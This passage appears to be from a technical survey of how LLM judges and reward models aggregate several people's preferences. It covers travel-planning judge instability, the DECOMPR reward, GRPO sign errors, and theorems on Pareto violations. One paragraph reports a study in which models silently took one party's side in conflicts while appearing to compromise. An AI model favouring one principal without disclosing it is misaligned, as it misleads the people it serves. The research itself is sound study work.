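One request was for a weekend in Fuzhou for a photographer, a person with limited mobility and a person short of time. Changing only the order of the travellers' sections moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores for five orderings ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

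Pooled over the three judges, the variance of the scores was:

| Plans | Source of variation | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high quality | Rewording | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Medium and high quality | Exact repeats | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Low quality | Rewording | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

For the better plans, the variance from rewording grew 1.87-fold between two and eight travellers, although it peaked at five. The variance between exact repeats grew about as much, so larger groups seem to make these judges less consistent in general, not just more sensitive to wording. On medium-quality plans, Gemini's variance rose from 0.25 to 1.67, while Qwen's fell from 0.59 to 0.46. Zheng and colleagues suggest that scores for low-quality plans had little room to vary because they were near the bottom of the scale. These results come from five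 requests, so the exact growth rates may not hold in a larger sample.

They conclude that the instability comes from how a plan presents its stakeholders rather than from generic surface noise. Their breakdown only partly supports this. With eight travellers, reversing the explanation of a trade-off produced a variance of 0.93 and reordering the travellers produced 0.85, while changing bullets and spacing produced 0.52. But ordinary paraphrasing produced 0.84, almost as much as reordering the travellers.

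### How much of the variation comes from the weights

An overall score can change because the judge revises its view of how satisfied someone is, or because it changes how much that person counts. To separate these, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini give each traveller a satisfaction score and a weight, with the weights adding up to one. They then recalculated the totals with equal weights and the same satisfaction scores. They also tried a rubric, which combines five quality scores with fixed weights, and a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For medium- and high-quality plans, the variances from rewording were:

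| Scoring method | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 | Growth from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 | 2.01 |
| Satisfaction scores, judge's weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.58 |
| Satisfaction scores, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Rubric | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.18 |

The rubric and its weights are fixed, but the weights apply to qualities such as feasibility and fairness, not to people. When the judge scores "constraint satisfaction" for a group, it still implicitly decides whose constraints matter more.

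The growth was 1.20 with equal weights and 1.58 when the judge set the weights, mostly because of the gap at eight travellers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changes in the weights, because the judge's weights may also be unequal on average. Unequal weights can add variance even if they stay constant, since an error about someone with a large weight moves the total more. Fixing each weight at the judge's own average would have separated the two effects.

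A more direct measure compares the weights in one rewording, wᵢ, with their averages over all rewordings of the same plan, w̄ᵢ:

shift = Σ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ) · ûᵢ,

where ûᵢ is the judge's estimate of person i's satisfaction. This has the same form as the reweighting term between two options. In one rewording of a plan for five travellers, the satisfaction scores were 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6, and Gemini's weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 3.7. Its average weights were about 0.13, 0.14, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.26, which would have given about 4.4. The judge had moved weight towards the two unhappiest travellers, and this lowered the score by 0.69 points.

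Most shifts were smaller. With eight travellers, the average shift was 14% of the standard deviation of a plan's scores across its rewordings, and the 95th percentile was 38%. With two travellers, they were 3% and 11%. Weight drift explained only 2–7% of the total variance, so the satisfaction estimates were a much larger source of inconsistency on average. Drift had the largest effect on plans that served some people well and others badly.

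### A formula for the noise

To explain this pattern, Zheng and colleagues model the judge's score as

R̂ = Σ (wᵢ + ηᵢ) · (uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε.

Here wᵢ and uᵢ are the intended weight and true utility, ηᵢ is the drift in the weight, δᵢ is the error in the utility estimate, and ε is any remaining error. If all the errors average zero, the three kinds are independent of each other, and the δᵢ are independent across people, then

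Var(R̂) = Σ wᵢ² · Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σ ηᵢ · uᵢ) + Σ Var(ηᵢ) · Var(δᵢ) + Var(ε).

From left to right, the terms are estimation noise, aggregation noise, the interaction between the two, and residual noise. Better estimates of each person's utility reduce the estimation noise but not the aggregation noise. Fixed weights make every ηᵢ zero, which removes the aggregation noise and the interaction.

The aggregation noise has a simple form if every weight has the same variance v and every pair of weights has the same covariance. The weights always add up to one, so any increase for one person comes from the others, and each covariance must be −v/(n − 1). Substituting this into the variance of the sum gives

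aggregation noise = n²/(n − 1) · v · Var(u),

where Var(u) is the variance of utilities across the n people.

Take plan X, which gives Ana 10 and Ben 2, so Var(u) is 16. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.05, v is 0.0025 and the noise has a variance of 4 · 0.0025 · 16 = 0.16, or a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Moving 0.05 of the weight from Ben to Ana changes the score by 0.05 · (10 − 2) = 0.4, which matches. If both had a utility of 6, moving weight between them would not change the score.

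With eight travellers, four at 10 and four at 2, the same v gives a noise of about 0.37. But the average weight among eight people is 0.125, so a standard deviation of 0.05 is 40% of the average weight instead of 10%. If the standard deviation stays at 10% of the average weight, the noise falls to 0.02. Adding stakeholders therefore increases the noise only if the drift in each weight shrinks slowly enough as the group grows. Zheng and colleagues state this condition in their appendix.

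In their data, the weights varied by about 5% of their average with two travellers and 11% with eight. With these figures and the same spread of utilities, the formula gives roughly a third less aggregation noise with eight travellers than with two, so it doesn't explain on its own why the measured shifts grew. Satisfaction may have been more uneven in the larger groups, or the drift may have been concentrated on unusually happy or unhappy travellers, which the assumption of equal variances and covariances rules out.

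### From noisy scores to wrong updates

Unstable scores are especially harmful in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO calculates each reply's "advantage" by comparing its total score with the average for a group of replies to the same request. GDPO, which produced the menu-dependent weights described earlier, makes this comparison separately for each component of the score. In GRPO, training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, so a reply's score matters only relative to the others in its group.

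Suppose four replies deserve scores of 6.2, 6.4, 6.8 and 7.0, with an average of 6.6. If weight drift lowers the best reply's score by 0.69, as in the five-traveller example, that reply gets 6.31 and the average falls to 6.43. The best reply now has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely.

Zheng and colleagues calculate how often this happens if the judge's errors are independent and follow a normal curve. Let SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) be the variance of the true scores in the group divided by the variance of the errors. A reply whose true score is one standard deviation from the group's average then gets an advantage with the correct sign with probability

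Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)),

where G is the number of replies and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight replies, this is 86% when signal and noise are equal and 98% when the signal variance is four times as large. Replies closer to the average fare worse. At a quarter of a standard deviation, with equal signal and noise, the probability is only 61%.

The measured shifts don't show where real training falls on this scale, because the SNR depends on how much the true scores of different plans vary within a training group, which the experiment did not measure. The figures of 14% and 38% compare drift with the spread of scores for rewordings of a single plan, and that spread is itself noise.

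Checking whether a judge can tell replies apart wouldn't reveal drifting weights either. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge ties replies in a GRPO group, and fewer ties mean it distinguishes more pairs. But drifting weights also break ties, and the resulting score differences don't necessarily reflect quality.

### What drift implies for unanimity

The rewordings of each plan had the same content, so no traveller was better off under one version than another. The study therefore measures instability and does not test for Pareto violations. The claim that such judges can override unanimous preferences is an inference from the earlier conflict condition, which requires the reweighting term to be negative and at least as large in magnitude as the gain.

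The five-traveller plan scores about 4.4 with the judge's average weights. Suppose a better plan gives each traveller 0.6 more, but the judge scores it with the weights from the unusual rewording. The original plan scores 3.7 with those weights, so the better plan scores 3.7 + 0.6 = 4.3 and loses, although every traveller prefers it.

A shift that large is rare. The average shift with eight travellers was probably around 0.1 points, so typical drift would reverse only small unanimous improvements. Different plans might produce larger shifts than rewordings do, because differences in content could also affect the weights. Averaging many calls to the judge removes random drift, but the judge's average weights may still differ from one plan to another.

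A fairly simple direct test would be to take a plan, make a change that every traveller prefers, such as a lower price for the same hotel, and count how often the judge's score fails to rise. Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring how far a system satisfies such axioms, not only whether it does, so this rate would be a natural result to report. Finding the cause would also require an estimate of each person's satisfaction, because the judge might have missed someone's gain.

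### Fixing the weights before any plan exists

The proposed remedy, DECOMPR, separates estimating how well a plan serves each person from deciding how much each person counts. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) had used a similar division, predicting each person's agreement with a statement and then combining the predictions with a fixed formula. DECOMPR adds weights calculated for each request:

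1. A parser reads the request and the travellers' profiles, and lists each person's hard constraints, softer preferences and conflicts with others.
2. Fixed rules turn these lists into a difficulty score dᵢ. Hard constraints count fully, while soft preferences and conflicts count at a discount.
3. The weights are wᵢ = exp(dᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(dⱼ/τ), where a larger τ makes them more equal. They stay the same for every plan that answers the request.
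4. Once the system has written a plan, the evaluator scores it for one person at a time, using only that person's profile. It relies on facts checked with tools and on programmed constraint checks where possible. A language model judges the softer preferences, and a subjective checklist counts for at most 20%.
5. The reward is the weighted sum of the individual scores, which then goes to GRPO.

In one example, three travellers have difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3. With τ = 2, their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If a plan gives them satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, equal weights would give it an overall score of 0.72. DECOMPR gives it 0.55 because the plan serves the most demanding traveller badly.

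The weights are positive and don't depend on the plan, so if one plan has a higher estimate than another for every traveller, it always gets a higher reward. But the weights vary between requests, and like other weights that depend on the prompt, they can leave everyone worse off over several requests.

DECOMPR's weights are called "counterfactual-calibrated" because they are meant to reflect how much each person gives up by joining the group instead of travelling alone. DECOMPR uses difficulty as a proxy for this loss because it is easier to compute, but this could reward people for making demands. In the illustration, the second traveller's weight would rise from 0.09 to 0.42 if that person added four hard constraints of the same kind as the first traveller's.

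With τ = 5, the variance from rewording was 0.64, 0.79, 0.88 and 0.75 for 2, 3, 5 and 8 travellers, so it grew by a factor of 1.18 from two travellers to eight. DECOMPR was clearly steadier than the judge's own weights at eight travellers, slightly steadier at three, and no steadier at two or five.

### Does the remedy train a better planner?

Zheng and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 6,000 requests, using each scoring method in turn as the reward. They tested the resulting models on 650 other tasks, three times each. The tasks come from *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which defines group utility as the travellers' average utility minus a penalty for splitting up the group. It measures group fairness as the lowest traveller's utility as a percentage of the highest.

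| Training reward | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DECOMPR | **7.07** | **49.82** |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| No reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.11 |

DECOMPR did best on both measures, and it was the only reward that improved fairness. Its lead over the single overall score in fairness rose from 3% on easy tasks to 11% on hard ones, while its lead in group utility fell from 11% to 6%. The paper's claim that DECOMPR's advantage grows with difficulty is therefore true only of fairness.

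It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from fixing the weights. DECOMPR also estimates satisfaction separately for each person and checks facts with tools. The training experiment didn't include a version that kept these features but let the judge set the weights, or a version with equal weights. Stability alone doesn't explain the results, since training on the rubric produced lower group utility than training on the single overall score, even though the rubric's variance grew far less.

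The fairness measure can also conflict with the Pareto principle. Utilities of 3 and 7 are better for both people than utilities of 2 and 4, but their fairness is lower, at 43% rather than 50%.

The benchmark shares five authors with the DECOMPR study, so it is not fully independent. When Cheng and colleagues tested a range of leading models, fewer than 12% of any model's plans passed all the basic checks on transport, lodging, scheduling and costs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only travel planning. They add that other fields may lack tools for checking facts, in which case more of the reward would depend on a language model's estimates.

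### Evidence from other models and tasks

Most independent studies of how language models handle several people's interests ask the models to recommend or answer, not to judge. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options. In the main cases, one option had the highest total and another had the highest minimum. When told which rule to use, the models picked the right option in all 1,500 trials. With no rule, they usually made a recommendation, but repeating the same prompt changed it in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen. Presenting the ratings as a choice of restaurants or trips changed it in 14–24% of cases, though for Claude the rate was barely higher than with repetition alone.

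Almost every recommendation won under one of the two rules, so no other option was better for both people. But the models saw all five options at once, while a judge in GRPO may score each reply separately. If it scored plan X (10 for one person and 2 for the other) by the average and plan Y (11 and 3) by the minimum, X would win by 6 to 3, even though both rules rank Y higher.

Du also found that when users told the models not to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost always set out the alternatives and asked which to use. During training there is normally no user to ask, so the developer has to choose the rule beforehand. Calculating the total in code is also safer. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025) found that earlier models generally became less accurate at applying such rules once they had to handle about 100 ratings, ten times as many as in Du's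 cases.

Models can also favour one side without disclosing it. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of conflicting roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. When asked directly, the models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time, but only 22% of their answers to ordinary tasks stated it openly. They took one side in 45% of answers, and 35% of apparent compromises still leaned one way. For buyer and seller, 48% of answers favoured the buyer and 14% the seller. The order of the roles made little difference, unlike the order of travellers in the Fuzhou plan.

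Some evidence favours letting the judge combine the criteria itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes explicit aggregation, in which a formula combines scores on separate criteria, from implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads all the criteria and returns one score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.6 when trained with implicit aggregation, against 29.5 when trained on weighted criteria. A holistic judge may notice problems that a list of criteria misses. But these criteria describe qualities of an answer, such as whether it mentions a symptom, rather than the claims of different people, so a better overall score doesn't show that every person's interests had a stable weight.

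Separating the weights from the estimates also doesn't make the estimates accurate. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) compared how AI judges and legal experts rated the parties' satisfaction in 50 simulated disputes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the AI judges' agreement with the experts' majority view ranged from 0.23 to 0.36. The experts' average agreement with each other was only 0.34, so even a human panel may not be a reliable check on the utilities that DECOMPR adds up.

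## How reward models violate unanimity even with fixed weights

If every annotator compares every pair of replies and keeps the same positive weight throughout, a Bradley–Terry fit scores a reply they all prefer above the alternative. This guarantee assumes the reward model can give each reply any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the replies, so changing one score changes others. This restriction alone can reverse a unanimous preference, even when all annotators label carefully and have equal weight.

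### Linear social choice

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple version of the restriction, which they call linear social choice. Each option x is a list of numbers that describe its features, and its score is

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

Training sets the feature weights θ. Each annotator also ranks options by a weighted sum of the features, but with their own weights. A reward model built on a language model scores replies by such a weighted sum if developers train only its last layer, because the rest of the network turns each reply into a fixed list of features, called an embedding.

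Ge and colleagues prove that training in this setting can violate weak Pareto under most common losses. Their theorem covers every strictly convex loss, and every convex loss that never decreases as the rejected option's score rises relative to the chosen option's. The only other condition is that some score difference gives a lower loss than a tie, since otherwise a reward model that scored everything at zero would be optimal. The Bradley–Terry, hinge and exponential losses all qualify.

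The proof uses three options and a near-copy of each. For example, suppose the two features are a reply's length and its clarity, both measured relative to a reference reply. Ana and Ben each value a unit of length as much as a unit of clarity. Cleo wants short replies and doesn't care about clarity.

| Reply | Length | Clarity | Utility to Ana and to Ben | Utility to Cleo | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
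| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Short, edited | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

The long and medium replies also have edited copies, each 0.01 shorter than the original and equally clear. All three people compare all fifteen pairs of replies. They agree on only one pair, in which they all prefer the edited copy of the short reply to the original. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of about 0.46 and clarity about 0.02, so it scores that copy lower than the original.

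Ana's utilities for the long, medium and short replies are 3, 2 and 0, but the comparisons record only the order. When two people rank these replies one way and one person ranks them the opposite way, the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. Length alone (2, 1, 0) reproduces that spacing, so including clarity barely improves the fit. The only labels that clearly require it are those comparing the short reply with its edited version, and these two replies are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

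For general losses, the proof shows that one can always choose the options' positions and the split between the two groups to produce this result. The published version has a small error because it makes the gain in the second feature smaller than the loss in the first, so annotators who value both equally would prefer the original. Giving those annotators a large enough weight on the second feature fixes the argument.

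### What the restriction changes

Noothigattu and colleagues had shown that Bradley–Terry scores satisfy the Pareto principle when the scores aren't constrained by features. On the same 45 labels, an unconstrained fit ranks replies by total wins. The edited short reply has 7 wins and the original has 4, so the edited reply ranks higher.

A linear reward could also have respected the agreement, but minimising the loss leads to one that does not. Averaging the three people's feature weights gives a linear reward with weights of 1/3 on length and 2/3 on clarity, which puts the edited reply ahead by 0.01. Any average of annotators' feature weights that gives every person positive weight respects every unanimous preference, because it is the weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem.

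A score gap of 0.004 is probably harmless between two nearly identical replies, but a linear reward makes the same mistake, with a proportionally larger gap, when replies differ more in the same direction. Suppose the assistant later writes a reply that is one unit shorter than the short reply and two units clearer. All three people gain a full unit of utility from it, but it scores about 0.41 lower than the short reply. The training data contained no large difference in this direction, so training didn't correct the error.

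The violation disappears if the edited short reply is ten times as far from the original, at a length of −0.1 and a clarity of 0.2, and the other copies are moved by the same factor. The fitted weights become about 0.34 for length and 0.28 for clarity, so the edited reply scores higher than the original. The violation therefore depends on which replies people compared, as well as on the form of the reward model.

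### One annotator and a limited budget

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with an example that has only one annotator. The annotator's feature weights are v = (0.5, 1), and the options are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The options have utilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the annotator ranks a first, c second and b third. The reward vector θ must have length one, so θ₁² + θ₂² = 1.

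The best fit under this constraint is θ ≈ (0.998, 0.055). It scores c at about −0.094 and b at 0, so it contradicts the only person who supplied any data. The losses show why:

| Comparison | Distance between the options | Loss with the annotator's own direction | Loss with the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
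| Total | | 1.68 | **1.34** |

The annotator's own direction, scaled to length one, orders all three options correctly but with modest leads. Turning θ towards the first feature widens a's lead over both b and c, which reduces the loss by 0.40 in total. It also puts b and c in the wrong order, but they are so close together that this adds only 0.07 to the loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy describe the length of θ as a finite budget. Long comparisons, which are between options that are far apart, get more of this budget because turning θ changes their score differences most. Directions shared by many comparisons also get more, because the same turn benefits all of them. Here two of the three comparisons are long and point in almost the same direction, so together they determine the direction of θ.

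Without the constraint, the violation would not arise with a single annotator. Training could keep the annotator's own direction and scale up θ without limit, which brings every loss towards zero. When annotators disagree, however, a large score difference on a disputed pair produces a large loss for those who prefer the lower-scored option. If half of the annotators prefer each option, the average loss on the pair is lowest when the scores are equal and grows as they move apart. Disagreement therefore limits the size of θ much as an explicit constraint would. In the example with three annotators, their disputes over length used up the available size of θ, and clarity got almost no weight.

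### Larger reward models

Modern reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that flexibility of a fixed size doesn't guarantee Pareto. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree d, they construct a set of d(d + 1) + 2 options, with only two features and three annotators, on which the best fit violates Pareto. That is 4 options for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree ten.

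In this construction, two annotators want only more of the first feature, and one wants only more of the second. Between most options, a gain in the first feature comes with a larger loss in the second. The scores that best fit the votes then match the negative sum of the two features, and there are enough options to rule out every other polynomial of that degree. The proof then adds a near-copy of one option with slightly more of both features. All three annotators prefer the copy, but the fitted reward scores it lower than the original.

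Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block that outputs zero for negative inputs. For any fixed width of two or more, the failure occurs for some finite limit on the size of the network's parameters. The construction needs 27 options for a width of 2 and 1,683 for a width of 10. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers of a fixed architecture.

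Each of these theorems starts with a fixed model and constructs data on which that model violates unanimity. A developer already has the data and can choose a larger model. If that model is flexible enough to give each reply any score, the unrestricted guarantee holds again for the replies in the data. The theorems rule out any guarantee based on model size alone, but they don't show how often real comparison data resemble the constructed examples.

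*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that richer models solve the problem. It splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One part comes from features too coarse to tell replies apart, and it shrinks as the embedding becomes richer. The other comes from majority cycles that no single score can reproduce. The paper's lower bound on this second part rises as the embedding becomes richer, because finer distinctions expose more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

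This limits how well scores can fit the labels, but it isn't a violation of unanimity. Unrestricted scores can't reproduce a cycle either, yet they still respect Pareto when everyone labels every pair. A richer embedding also can't inherently raise total loss, because a reward model that can leave the extra features unused could match the coarser one's loss. The rise must come from how the experiments trained or restricted the final scoring layer.

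### Written principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when a reward model's voters are written rules than when they are thousands of annotators, who will rarely all agree. They treat each principle in methods such as Constitutional AI (be helpful, honest or harmless, for example) as a voter that prefers whichever reply follows it better. If the reward model violates unanimity, it can give a reply a higher reward than another that is more helpful and less toxic.

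Unanimous agreement is much more likely among a few voters than among many. If each voter independently prefers a reply with probability 0.8, three voters all prefer it 51% of the time, but a hundred almost never do. Real votes aren't independent, and principles may conflict by design, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do. But one reply should still be better on every principle fairly often, for instance when the other is a bad answer.

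Hollender and Kraiczy also think linear preferences are more realistic for principles than for people. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that some high-level concepts correspond roughly to directions in a language model's embedding. "Less toxic" could plausibly be such a direction, but one person's overall taste in replies probably isn't.

Unanimity among principles matters less morally than unanimity among people, though. Overriding a principle wrongs nobody, and the list may leave out something important. If no principle mentions brevity, a long-winded reply can score higher than a shorter one on every principle, even though every user would prefer the shorter one. The main argument for Pareto here is that a developer who chose the principles has no reason to want a reward that goes against all of them.

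### Enforcing unanimity on a list of options

Ge and colleagues first tried training on one label for each pair, the majority's choice. If the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking that some linear reward can produce, the fitted reward now gives that ranking. This property is called pairwise majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule based only on the majority's choice in each pair can still violate the Pareto principle. Such a rule treats a preference held by everyone the same as one held by 51%, so when it has to give up some majority preference, it may give up a unanimous one.

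Their repair is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options that it beats by majority. The rule works down the ranking one place at a time:

1. It rules out any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
2. Among the rankings that remain and that some linear reward can produce, it finds the options that could come first, and puts the one with the highest Copeland score there.
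3. It keeps that choice and fills second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

Step 1 always leaves at least one ranking, because each annotator's own ranking is linear and respects every unanimous preference. The rule satisfies Pareto and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts an option first whenever a majority ranks it first, and a winning option still wins if an annotator moves it up in their ranking.

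With Ana, Ben and Cleo, the rule adopts the ranking that Ana and Ben share. Cleo's preferences have no effect, and a minority's preferences would have none even if the split were 51 to 49. The majority still prevails under the Bradley–Terry fit, but a larger minority reduces its lead.

A second problem is that the guarantee covers only the options on the list. A weight of 1 on length and 0.6 on clarity ranks the six replies correctly, with the edited short reply just ahead of the original. But if a new reply is one unit shorter than the short reply and 1.5 units clearer, all three people prefer it, yet it scores 0.1 lower. This is a serious limitation because reward models exist to score new replies.

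Applying the rule also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which option the majority prefers in each pair. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from samples, or predicting each person's full ranking from a few labels. Sampling can show that a preference is not unanimous, but can't fully establish unanimity. The computation is manageable because the number of small linear programs required grows with the square of the number of options. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a way to understand and compare methods and don't claim that it trains better models.

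### Choosing what people compare

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. They prove that a linear reward satisfies the Pareto principle if the comparisons cover every direction in the embedding equally and the two options are always the same distance apart. At least two annotators must have different preference directions, and the loss must meet conditions that Bradley–Terry satisfies. The guarantee also covers pairs that nobody has compared.

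The proof relies on symmetry. When the data are spread perfectly evenly across directions, each annotator's loss for a θ of a given length depends only on the angle between θ and that annotator's vector, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose the fitted θ gives the wrong order for some change that everyone wants. Tilting θ towards that change, while keeping its length the same, reduces its angle to every annotator's vector. Everyone's loss falls, so the original θ can't have been the best fit.

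Both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto can fail again if the directions are evenly covered but some have longer comparisons than others. Developers can equalize the lengths fairly easily by dividing each embedding difference by its length before calculating the loss. In the one-annotator example, this moves the best θ to about (0.706, 0.708). Option c then scores only slightly higher than b, because two of the three comparisons still point in nearly the same direction.

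Balancing the directions is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest analysing the embedding differences to find neglected directions, then giving comparisons in those directions more weight or collecting more of them. They leave open how many comparisons this would take. A language model's embedding typically has thousands of dimensions, and replies to one prompt tend to vary along only a few, so covering every direction seems infeasible. It might be more practical to target directions that all the principles favour, since those are the ones the Pareto principle applies to.

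Rebalancing changes how often each kind of comparison counts, which also changes the outcome where people disagree. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether common comparisons should have more influence, since they may be common because users care about them. Even perfectly balanced data doesn't guarantee pairwise majority consistency, though they doubt that it should. When votes are split between two directions, that property requires the reward to jump from one to the other as the majority switches, and a gradual shift seems more reasonable.

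### Dividing the probability among options

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want each reply's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best, which they call population-proportional alignment. This drops the requirement that training should favour one best reply. Under standard training, without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, 51% support for a reply is enough for the system to give it every time.

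Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares, but they do limit them. If only 35% of people prefer A to C, at most 35% can have A as their favourite. For each option, Kim and colleagues take its worst result against any other option, uᵢ, as an upper limit on its share, and set

probability of option i = uᵢ / Σ uⱼ.

For the 23 people who ranked A, B and C in the first section, this gives:

| Option | Votes in its worst contest | Probability | True share of favourites |
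|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 23 | 28% | 35% |
| B | 11 of 23 | 38% | 39% |
| C | 10 of 23 | 34% | 26% |

Their version of Pareto efficiency requires that if everyone ranks y above y′, the system gives y at least as much probability as y′. This allows the two to be equally likely, but the formula goes further and never selects an option that loses some contest unanimously, because that option's worst result is zero. This holds only if the same mix of people labels every pair. In the four-hotel example, Ana and Ben labelled different pairs, and every hotel loses some contest outright. Every worst result is therefore zero, and the formula can't assign probabilities.

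The condition also compares only single options, not lotteries over them. Suppose Ana's favourite city is worth 9 to her and 0 to Ben, Ben's favourite is worth 9 to him and 0 to her, and the coast is worth 8 to each. Each option gets half the votes in every contest, so the system proposes each a third of the time. Ana and Ben then each get about 5.7 on average, although both would rather have the coast every time. Kim and colleagues note that their idea of proportionality depends only on people's top choices. In this example, that leaves out the coast, which Ana and Ben each value almost as much as their favourite.

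Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for standard training. But every group that shared a favourite film got at least 49% of its proportional share of the recommendations, while standard training gave some groups none. Groups could also gain much less by misreporting their preferences. A softer version of the method moves gradually between the two results. But Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some share and always choose an option that beats all the others by majority.

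### Why training works anyway

Reward models have helped produce very capable assistants, which is surprising if they fail such basic tests. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way companies collect labels avoids much of the problem. The paper focuses on majority rule, which the Bradley–Terry fit can violate even with unrestricted scores. Noothigattu and colleagues had also found that such models don't always follow the majority. If three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, a majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because it wins 7 pairwise comparisons to A's 6.

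Xiao and colleagues point out that labels are expensive, so usually only one person judges each pair. The fit counts the votes each option wins, and the Copeland rule counts the contests it wins. With only one vote per contest, these counts are the same. So if one option beats all the others in the labels, the fit puts it first, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it.

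This explains why a reward model follows its labels, but we can infer less from it about whether the model follows the population. When only one person judges each pair, that person's choice counts as the majority. Suppose a reply would win 60% of the population's votes against each of eight rivals. If a different randomly chosen annotator judges each pair, the chance that the reply wins all eight is below 2%. The reply may still rank first with fewer wins, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

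Pareto fails under the same assumption, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, one annotator prefers the first reply to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. All three replies get equal scores, so the scores don't reflect the only label on each pair. They regard this as unavoidable when one person's preferences can form a cycle. But the four-hotel example also violates Pareto, even though Ana and Ben each have a consistent ranking.

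For developers who can afford several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with a single majority label. If everyone ranks all the replies and the scores are unrestricted, the fit then satisfies Pareto as well as the majority conditions. As with ordinary labels, this is because a reply that everyone prefers to another always has more wins. However, a 51% majority then counts as much as unanimity. With a linear reward, the Pareto guarantee disappears again, because Ge and colleagues' theorem covers every linear rule based only on majorities.

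## Differing beliefs, differing patience and whether unanimity should bind

When people disagree about what will happen, or about how much the future matters, an aggregate that respects their unanimous preferences may have to change the weight it gives each person. Yet some of these unanimous preferences seem to be poor guides to what anyone should do.

Suppose an assistant will book dinner for Ana and Ben after tomorrow's walk. Each person's favourite restaurant is worth 10 to them and 0 to the other, and a third restaurant is worth 6 to each. The weather doesn't affect how much they enjoy dinner, but Ana thinks the chance of rain is 90% and Ben thinks it is 20%. With equal, fixed weights, the assistant always books the third restaurant, because its average value is 6 and either favourite's is 5. Both people would rather have an assistant that books Ana's favourite if it rains and Ben's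 if it stays dry, because Ana then expects 0.9 · 10 = 9 and Ben expects 0.8 · 10 = 8.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, work out what an efficient agent must do in such cases. Here "efficient" means that no other policy would give one person more expected utility, by that person's own beliefs, without giving someone else less by theirs. After observing o, the agent has to use weights proportional to

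wᵢ · Pᵢ(o),

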